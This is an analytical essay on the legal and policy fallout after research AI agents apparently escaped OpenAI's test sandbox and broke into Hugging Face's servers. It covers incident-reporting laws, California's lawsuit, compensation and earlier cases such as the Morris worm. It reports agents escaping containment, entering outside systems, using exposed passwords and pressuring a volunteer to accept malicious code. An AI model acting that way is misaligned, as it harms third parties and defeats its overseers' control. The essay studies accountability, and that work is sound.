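Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The July attack could qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection law if the agents took personal data, but it isn't obvious that either applies.

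The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission approved in 2025, is much more helpful. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. The breach category expressly includes cyberattacks. Signatories must explain the chain of events and the root cause as far as they know them, send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

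An attack in which agents took control of production servers and copied private source code is surely a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act doesn't cover research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research model. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law covered at most the few attacking agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. However, the code's signatories, including OpenAI, agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. So OpenAI had a good reason to report under the code, though a court might not have agreed that the Act required it.

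Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office has to announce that a report exists, so outsiders may not learn whether OpenAI filed one. The Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's admission.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's | Serious harm; the code adds cybersecurity breaches |
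| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | No automatic publication of reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
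| July attack | Not reportable, according to the state | Not in force; probably not reportable | Probably reportable under the code |

Large developers face much higher maximum fines in Europe than in California. A developer with €10 billion in annual sales could face a European fine of up to €300 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, one forty-thousandth of the $40 billion that OpenAI received from its investor SoftBank, according to Rijo. That fine would hardly matter to a company of that size, which would comply to protect its reputation or its relations with the state.

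### What an earlier report could have changed

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so OpenAI would not have missed any of them before it knew about the attack. It could have met any of them by filing its public post of 21 July. A broader definition of an incident would have mattered more, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings weeks earlier. The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had counted an agent breaking out of its sandbox as an incident.

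| What OpenAI's staff had learned | Date | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 5-day rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using Artifactory as a route into the network | 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| An unauthorised user was inside Artifactory | 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

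The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Under a 72-hour or five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to send the state two reports before then. Under California's 15-day deadline, the first report would have been due during the attack.

Reporting the message board to the state would probably have required somebody with the authority to keep the tests switched off to read about it before 7 July, when OpenAI restarted them. A company normally asks its lawyers and a senior manager to approve such a report. OpenAI's responders found the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July attack did not learn of it. A report would not have stopped the evaluation by itself, since the Office of Emergency Services couldn't have ordered OpenAI to halt it and might not have understood why the warning mattered.

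A reporting law also needs a duty to monitor, because if the deadline starts at discovery, a developer that doesn't look for intrusions never has to report them. Anthropic's first intrusion happened in January, and the law would have allowed it to stay undiscovered indefinitely. The EU code includes a duty to monitor, requiring signatories to use suitable methods to identify serious incidents. California law protects frontier developers' employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That could help when staff have noticed something managers would rather ignore, but not when nobody has read the logs.

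### What the victims had to report

Hugging Face had no such freedom, because data-breach laws put the duty to report on whoever holds the data, even when someone else caused the breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to notify a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. New York and California give companies 30 days to notify residents whose sensitive personal information an intruder has taken. A company that stores data for its customers generally has to tell those customers promptly too.

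Hugging Face may not have needed to send many of these notices. The five customer datasets concerned hacking benchmarks, so they probably held little information about private individuals. The search records that the agents read could be more sensitive. But Hugging Face had to work this out while it believed a hostile stranger had its data.

The records of OpenAI's agents showed where the stolen files had gone, which Hugging Face needed to know for these decisions. A regulator judging the risk to individuals would want to know whether the files were still exposed. No breach law clearly required OpenAI to share this information, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code expressly requires a developer whose agents break into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation.

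This omission matters even more for victims who don't know they were breached, such as the organisations that first heard of their intrusions from Anthropic. A company's own reporting deadlines normally start only when it learns of the breach. If an agent had accessed people's personal details, those people could have waited months for a warning because nobody had read the agent's transcript.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises businesses to check whether their contracts with cloud and AI suppliers require notice of an incident that starts elsewhere on a shared platform. This is sensible, but it wouldn't help a company attacked by the agent of a developer it has no contract with. A statute could deal with this by requiring a developer that finds its agent has broken into a system to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours, even if it can't yet explain why the break-in happened.

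### California's lawsuit

California's reporting law did not cover the July attack, so Bonta turned to much older laws. He opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on the 30th. Duball described the subpoena as an attempt to make the company give more detail about the models' security and risks (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its business arm in San Francisco Superior Court.

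The complaint has two counts, neither under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring described in its own safety framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). This part of the case looks fairly strong because OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, though the result may depend on exactly what it had promised.

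The second count is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Californian cities and counties once used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from old houses. Applying it to an escaped AI evaluation is more ambitious, because Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's testing threatens the public in general, not only the companies its agents attacked. The California Attorney General's office argued in its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

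Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalties would be only $400,000. But courts have often counted violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum. An order about how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a penalty of either size.

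OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state had singled the company out for problems that other major AI companies share. He described OpenAI's work since July as "an extensive and transparent effort" and promised to keep cooperating (Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face*). The first point is fair, because Anthropic, Meta and Google had also had intrusions, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had publicly disclosed only a third of its incidents.

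### How to read the figure of 80

Bonta's complaint is one side's case, and he makes most of its allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase used for facts that the plaintiff can't confirm directly. The figure of over 80 is more reliable than most of the allegations because he says OpenAI admitted it to his office. The figure of 27 is the number of incidents that OpenAI made public, not the number of reports filed under SB 53.

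The two figures leave more than 50 incidents unaccounted for, but "lost control" could mean many things. An agent that took over a machine inside OpenAI might count, even if it never reached the internet. The attorney general's office made this less clear in its announcement by calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". Rijo points out that the complaint describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outside parties, so the total should not be read as the number of organisations OpenAI's agents broke into.

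Some secondary coverage has named RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby language, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, among the targets. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta mentions, without naming them, databases of code that "powers countless applications" and informational websites valuable to the public. These descriptions fit RubyGems and Wikimedia but don't confirm that they were targets. He also mentions foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, which is more alarming than anything OpenAI reported about July.

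Bonta got at least one part of the July chronology wrong, or described it very loosely. He wrote that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's August account, its internal alert came first, and Hugging Face's reply then established the connection.

In the dispute over the subpoena, Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says it sent a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the journalist had asked OpenAI for comment on the allegations. If Bonta's description is right, the state obtained much less in nearly seven weeks under a subpoena than METR and Redwood saw in six days with OpenAI's permission.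 A company may well resist an official more than a researcher because the official can sue it. Legislators could reduce such disputes by listing the records a developer must hand over after an incident, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each request.

### Congress, the FTC and the Paris Call

Members of Congress began with a request. On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked Sam Altman for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), expressed concern that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". It set no deadline and requested no documents. The letter mattered because members of both parties signed it, and new federal powers would probably need support from both.

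Members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee also wrote to Altman in September to ask about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. The hearing at which METR's president testified was held at the end of that month. Altman was able to decline the invitation because it was not a subpoena.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, CBS News reported in October. The agency was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, much as Bonta is using California's. It can compel answers about past incidents, but a subpoena to two companies doesn't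 require developers to report future ones.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the United States did not, and the document sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web. Shared alerts could have been very useful in July, when several developers were using test environments with the same fault, because an alert from one might have led the others to disconnect theirs. But a voluntary promise is least likely to bind the companies that are most reluctant to disclose. Google's and Meta's models had broken into outside companies too, and Meta had also refused to sign the EU's code in 2025.

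### Objections to mandatory reporting

A broad definition could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Coding agents regularly do things nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file, and SB 1047's phrase about acting without a user's request might cover many of these actions. The Reason Foundation fears that companies will file paperwork that satisfies the law without improving anyone's understanding. It criticises the quarterly risk summaries in particular, because they are due even when nothing has changed.

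A state could set a better threshold than injury by requiring a report whenever an agent enters, or tries to enter, an outside party's system without permission, even if no harm follows. That would cover the July incident and the intrusions by Anthropic's agents, but not an agent that damages its own user's files. The number of reports should be manageable. Even if all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control had qualified, a small office could have read that many short reports.

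Fear of legal consequences is a harder problem, because a developer that reports an intrusion may be giving prosecutors and private claimants evidence against it. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, and the number appeared in the introduction to his lawsuit. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed, and some will advise their clients to count fewer incidents as losses of control.

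Aviation regulators dealt with a similar fear by separating reports from punishment. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Congress used a related approach in its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under that law, courts can't accept a company's report as evidence, although investigators can still prove the same facts from other records. A frontier AI law could offer similar protection for prompt and honest reports while penalising concealment far more heavily than California does now. A careless developer might then escape some punishment by reporting quickly. That seems acceptable for a first report, which often wouldn't be made otherwise, but not for a developer that keeps making the same mistake.

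Reports could also leak, and a government office that collected descriptions of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. But officials don't need working attack code to know that an agent has escaped, and the brief description SB 53 requires need not contain any. The developer can send technical details separately to the software's maker, as OpenAI did with JFrog. California also exempts the reports from public-records requests, and officials who pass them on must consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

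The last difficulty is that, because of this secrecy, the public may never see what developers report. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. Ziosi acknowledges that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the system well but aren't all neutral about it.

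Checking by the state may be enough for attack methods and victims' names, but it is a poor substitute for a public account of how a developer let its agents escape, which other organisations running similar tests could learn from. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an aggregated, anonymised summary of critical safety incidents each year. The attack on Hugging Face might not even be counted in it, because the state decided that it was not a critical safety incident.

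## Who should pay: compensation and cyber-defence funding

Fines under these laws would go to public authorities, not to the organisations that had to clean up after the agents, and Bonta is not suing on Hugging Face's behalf. Hugging Face had made its own request four days after OpenAI's admission, but it did not ask for reimbursement.

### What Delangue asked for

In his 25 July post calling for the agents' traces, Delangue also asked OpenAI to commit "$100 million worth of computing power". He wanted the Hugging Face community, the people who share models and data on its site, to use it to build cyber defences "with the best open and closed models". "The first autonomous agent cyberattack is an unprecedented event," he wrote. "It deserves an unprecedented response!" OpenAI did not publicly agree to provide the computing power, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces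 and $100M*.

The request would probably cost OpenAI less than $100 million. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI sells access to its models at a margin of about 70%. At that margin, credits with a list price of $100 million would cost OpenAI about $30 million. OpenAI's own investigation had used 3 million hours of processor time by early August, which experts told Forlini was probably worth around $7 million. If OpenAI gave raw computing time instead of credits, $100 million would buy about 14 times as much at that rate.

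On 31 July a CNN interviewer asked Delangue whether he would sue if OpenAI refused. "We don't want to," he replied. He said that AI needed collaboration more than conflict, and that Hugging Face was "a tiny startup with like 200 people" without the legal resources or the will for a court case. Novak (2026) notes in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that Delangue also reminded viewers that the attack was a crime. Delangue described his talks with OpenAI as "good conversations", but he wanted the law to keep such attacks illegal and hold companies accountable for them, which meant relying on somebody else to enforce it.

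The point about legal resources is weaker now, because Nvidia, which can easily afford a lawsuit, agreed on 3 September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*. But Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI, so it may be no keener to sue than Delangue was.

### When the hosted models refused

Delangue's interest in computing power came partly from the attack. Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to read the log of the intruder's actions, and first tried leading commercial models, which run on their makers' servers. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the makers' safety filters blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis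 took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company's systems. Delangue later said in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026) that the model was a version Nvidia had modified.

People drew different lessons from this. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, argued that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, blamed restrictions imposed by the White House (Michigan Public, 2026, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*). The government had made Anthropic suspend its Fable model in June, and Anthropic brought it back with a filter that it admitted would reject some harmless requests.

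Hugging Face was more careful than either of them, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This seems right, since a filter that blocks an investigator also blocks some criminals. Vetting defenders in advance, as OpenAI's trusted-access programme does, would solve much of the problem, but not for a company that first needs access during a weekend break-in. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model of their own tested and ready before an attack, but running a large open model takes expensive hardware. A reader commenting under its notice asked whether organisations without that hardware were left exposed.

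The refusals are a good reason to give defenders more computing power, but a weaker reason to make OpenAI pay for it, because Hugging Face hasn't said whose models refused.

Hugging Face also had an interest in the answer. It had helped found Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that defenders need open models they can run themselves. The Next Web pointed out that Hugging Face, one of the alliance's 37 members, was asking OpenAI, which was not a member, to pay for the alliance's work. Delangue may still be right about what defenders need, but if OpenAI did provide the $100 million, someone other than Hugging Face should decide who gets it.

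### Repayment, help and a common fund

Delangue asked for a fund to protect everyone exposed to attacks like this one, and OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with its own security. A victim would normally ask first to be repaid for what the attack cost it, and neither proposal would do that for Hugging Face.

Repayment is the easiest of the three to justify. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI could have prevented the expense by stopping an evaluation that its own responders had flagged. The main objection is that Hugging Face contributed to the damage, because its servers would run code hidden in an uploaded dataset and its weekend alerts were too slow. Some of the money it spent afterwards also bought improvements it needed anyway. OpenAI should therefore repay less than the full amount, but it should still repay Hugging Face.

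OpenAI's help included forensic work, a contribution to Hugging Face's post-mortem and a place in its trusted-access programme. The forensic work was valuable because only OpenAI had the agents' records. The programme is more questionable. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, called it "a sales funnel" because the victim became a customer for the defensive side of the models that had attacked it. That description is harsh, but it costs a developer little to give away its own product, and the victim may prefer another company's. A developer should offer such help in addition to repayment, not instead of it.

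The case for a fund is that repaying Hugging Face would not protect other organisations, such as a hospital or water company that a criminal attacks next year with similar tools. Security experts told Axios in July that within months, freely downloadable models would be able to do what OpenAI's had done. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, said "our defenses are not prepared to keep up" (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*).

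Critics of the fund say OpenAI simply ran a badly configured test. The Next Web argued that, if so, one company made one mistake and "owes an apology rather than a fund". TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) similarly said the case for an industry-wide response is less clear if the fault was operational. Delangue's own comments on CBS give the critics some support. He compared the agents to a dishwasher that leaks or gets the wrong detergent, and said OpenAI's engineers had "made some mistakes".

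OpenAI's August report contains evidence for both sides. The agents found flaws that no engineer knew about, but OpenAI also restarted the tests two days after finding an intruder in Artifactory. Either way, an apology isn't enough. If a plumber floods the flat downstairs through carelessness, that carelessness is why they have to pay for the ceiling. The misconfiguration argument therefore weakens the case for the fund, at least as a debt that OpenAI owes alone, but strengthens the case for repayment.

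A fund would make more sense if every developer that runs hacking tests paid into it, since agents from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into outside companies. The Next Web suggested that OpenAI had little incentive to pay $100 million because doing so would set a price for an accident that is likely to recur. A known price would be an advantage for everyone else, because developers could compare the cost of an escape with the cost of a better sandbox.

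### How $100 million compares with the cost of a breach

Hugging Face's losses are not public, so any comparison with Delangue's $100 million is only an illustration. That figure is about 22 times the average cost of a data breach in 2023, which was $4.45 million according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. It is about ten times the American average in 2025, which IBM's survey put at $10.22 million.

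These averages include the costs of notifying customers and losing their business, which were probably small for Hugging Face. They also cover companies of very different sizes. Even so, they suggest that $100 million is far more than Hugging Face plausibly lost. Delangue didn't present the figure as an estimate of losses, so OpenAI could reject it and still owe Hugging Face a few million dollars.

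### Computer-trespass law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue as well as letting prosecutors bring charges. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, list the offences that might apply:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information;
- accessing one with intent to defraud;
- knowingly sending code that intentionally causes damage;
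- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result.

They consider the last of these the most promising, because OpenAI ran a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended to enter Hugging Face's servers, and no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI agent commits the intrusion.

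Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim against Porsche, which had sent its cars a remote software update that caused unintended damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and done more harm than he expected.

Both cases help Hugging Face less than they appear to, because Porsche meant to send the update and Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. This difference in intent is the best answer to Schneier's question about how this case differs from the Morris worm, though it becomes less convincing with each warning that OpenAI's staff had and did not act on.

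To bring a civil claim under the Act, the victim usually also has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. The Act rules out claims for negligently designed software, so a victim can't sue just because OpenAI built a bad sandbox. The victim has two years to sue, which gives Hugging Face until July 2028.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the Act against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. No charges against OpenAI are publicly known.

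California's computer crime law may be easier to use. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, partly under this law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the suit alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something you strongly suspect.

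LASST also relies on a California law in force since January that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Even with the January law, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew enough. Its best evidence is that OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, but they could have seen this without knowing that an agent would break into somebody's servers.

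LASST, which wasn't hacked, says the incident diverted its work and resources, and it wants a court order restricting how OpenAI operates. Hugging Face won't receive anything even if LASST wins. The California law allows the owner of a computer to claim damages, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, but Hugging Face would have to bring that claim itself.

European victims may have fewer legal options. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, sees a possible gap in Britain's main hacking law, passed in 1990, because it isn't clear whether releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly is an offence. A new EU directive on defective products, due to apply from December, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from commercial AI software. But it protects individuals, not companies, and OpenAI never put its research model on the market.

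### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss that the law recognises. The victim doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to enter anyone's servers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to make AI developers pay regardless of fault if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would therefore have to prove carelessness, which is hard while nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

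Anat Lior of Drexel University was more optimistic. She compared an AI accident to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court can infer fault from what happened without examining the software. The comparison fits Anthropic's cases well, because a test environment that is supposed to be offline shouldn't be connected to the internet. OpenAI could reply that even careful companies fall victim to zero-days, a defence that would have been fairly good in May but was weaker by July, because its agents had already taken over the same software once.

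Carelessness may be easier to prove than a loss the law will compensate. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the right tool for harm from advanced AI models, but discusses it mainly as a response to serious risks of physical injury. Hugging Face lost staff time and money. In many American states, the economic loss rule restricts claims for purely financial losses when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged their property, so Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that compromised servers count as damaged property.

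### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The closest recent precedent is a faulty update sent out in July 2024 by CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI later hired to check its account. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. ASIS International reports that Delta also asked for punitive damages and its legal costs, and that CrowdStrike filed its own suit.

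The latest known ruling came on 16 May 2025, when Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue. Delta had argued that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tested the update on a single computer, and CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". The judge found this enough for a gross negligence claim under the lenient standard that applies at this stage, as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reported. She also allowed a computer trespass claim, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike had installed an unauthorised back door.

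News reports differ on whether the judge dismissed all of Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the claim was thrown out. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that a narrower version survived. ch-aviation also reports that only parts of it were dismissed, and adds that the case could now move towards trial and the discovery stage before it, when each side must hand over evidence.

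Delta's biggest problem is its contract with CrowdStrike, which limits what CrowdStrike has to pay. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company either to win or to owe "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of Delta's claimed losses. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's view that Georgia's economic loss rule also severely restricts claims outside the contract. The gross negligence claim reportedly survived only because Delta alleged a special relationship of trust, which courts rarely find between two businesses.

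Delta's chief executive complained that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said that its chief executive had contacted him and got no reply, according to Fortune (2024). The dispute could affect the damages, because courts generally expect victims to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. A company in Hugging Face's position should probably accept useful help from a developer, provided it doesn't sign away its claim in return.

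Delta's case shows where Hugging Face would be stronger and where it would be weaker.

| | Delta against CrowdStrike | Hugging Face against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to be on the computers | Yes, as a supplier; Delta disputes how far it went | None for the agents' break-in |
| Contract limiting the claim | Yes | None known that covers the attack |
| Admission of fault | "Horribly wrong" | Earlier signals "should have" triggered a response |
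| Human decision behind the harm | CrowdStrike chose to send the update | OpenAI chose to run the test but not the attack |
| Loss | Claimed $500 million, mostly from cancelled flights | Undisclosed, mostly the cost of responding |

OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face's site, so Hugging Face might argue that OpenAI breached its contract by breaking the site's terms of service. That argument would depend on what the terms cover, because the agents used other people's accounts.

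Hugging Face could probably prove that OpenAI was at fault more easily than it could prove a large loss. The agents reached little customer data and didn't tamper with the public site, so Hugging Face would be claiming mainly for specialists' fees and staff time. It would also struggle to show that its reputation suffered. OpenAI's lawyers would certainly mention that Nvidia agreed to pay nearly three times Hugging Face's 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion, and that Forlini thought the attack had raised the company's profile and helped to attract the offer.

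### What the developers have paid

No payment by OpenAI to Hugging Face or any other affected party is publicly known. On 3 September, the day Nvidia announced its purchase, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models for others, along with training and technical support. It gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, non-profits and the maintainers of open-source software, and aims for them to use all the subsidised access within six months.

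This is ten times what Delangue requested, and it will go to organisations that need help more than Hugging Face does. But OpenAI did not present it as compensation, and the announcement doesn't mention Hugging Face. It also differs from his request because recipients get OpenAI's models and can't spend the money on open ones. The word "subsidised" suggests that some of them may have to pay part of the price. In its complaint, LASST criticises OpenAI's wider campaign for better cyber defence, accusing the company of leaving others to bear the costs of its unsafe decisions.

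OpenAI was already giving defenders credits before the July attack, having announced $10 million in grants in April for using its models in cyber defence. Those grants should not count as redress for the attack. The computing time OpenAI spent on its investigation isn't redress either, and neither are its new security controls, because OpenAI needed both for its own purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that the controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of OpenAI's training.

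Neither Anthropic nor Meta is publicly known to have paid, or pledged to pay, the organisations its models broke into. They may have settled privately, since they haven't named those organisations and a settlement would normally be confidential.

### Affected parties with little bargaining power

Delangue could get a meeting with OpenAI's executives and an interview on CNN, but other people affected by AI agents could not. They include the volunteer whom AISI's agent pressed to accept malicious code, the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, and the people whose exposed passwords OpenAI's agents used.

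Most of these people lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a maintainer spends ten hours checking a project for malicious code, and a professional would charge $100 an hour for the work. The loss is $1,000, which is below the federal law's usual threshold and would pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time. A thousand people with the same loss would be owed $1 million in total, but each would still have little reason to sue.

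Suing may not work for people harmed indirectly, even when their losses are large. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court in Texas dismissed a class action against the company by airline passengers whose flights were disrupted, ruling in June 2025 that federal airline law overrides such claims. That obstacle applies only to airlines, but the customers of a company that an agent breaks into are also one step removed from the developer, and would have trouble proving that the developer owed them anything.

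People also can't claim compensation for an intrusion they don't know about. In July OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners" directly about the accounts its agents had entered. Service owners are not the account holders, so a person whose password the agents used may have to rely on the service to tell them.

Developers could deal with small losses without going to court. When a developer notifies an affected party, it could offer to pay the reasonable cost of checking and repairing that party's systems, at a published hourly rate and without asking for proof of fault. Larger or disputed claims could go to an independent arbitrator. Some people would exaggerate their hours, but the developer could check claims against its own records of which systems the agents had touched. The cost would be trivial for a company that can commit $1 billion to cyber defence.

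Several organisations may share the blame for an intrusion, as they did when Irregular's test environments let agents reach the internet. Axios noted that responsibility can fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent or the user who gave it a task. A small victim shouldn't have to work out which of them is responsible, so the developer that was running the agent should pay first. It can then recover what it can from its contractor, since it chose the contractor and has the contract.

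## What earlier software and cyber incidents show

Any scheme for repaying small victims relies on the developer to say truthfully which systems its agents touched. Other organisations have had to explain software failures and break-ins that harmed outsiders, although OpenAI called the July attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). In five well-known American cases, enough information later became public to check the responsible organisation's first public account.

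### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, which is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. It spread by exploiting flaws in Unix software, guessing weak passwords and using connections between machines that had been set to trust one another.

Morris had tried to limit the worm's copying. According to the appeals court that later upheld his conviction, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would run this check, and computers filled up with copies and stopped working.

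Morris did not come forward. He had released the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its connection with Cornell. Once he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. *The New York Times* named him on 5 November.

People other than its author had to work out what the 1988 Internet worm did. The General Accounting Office's report to Congress, *Computer Security* (1989), found that users didn't know whom to tell about the worm or how. University experts still removed it from most sites within two days, because they had captured copies to study. Spafford based his analysis in *The Internet Worm Program* on two independent reconstructions of the worm's code.

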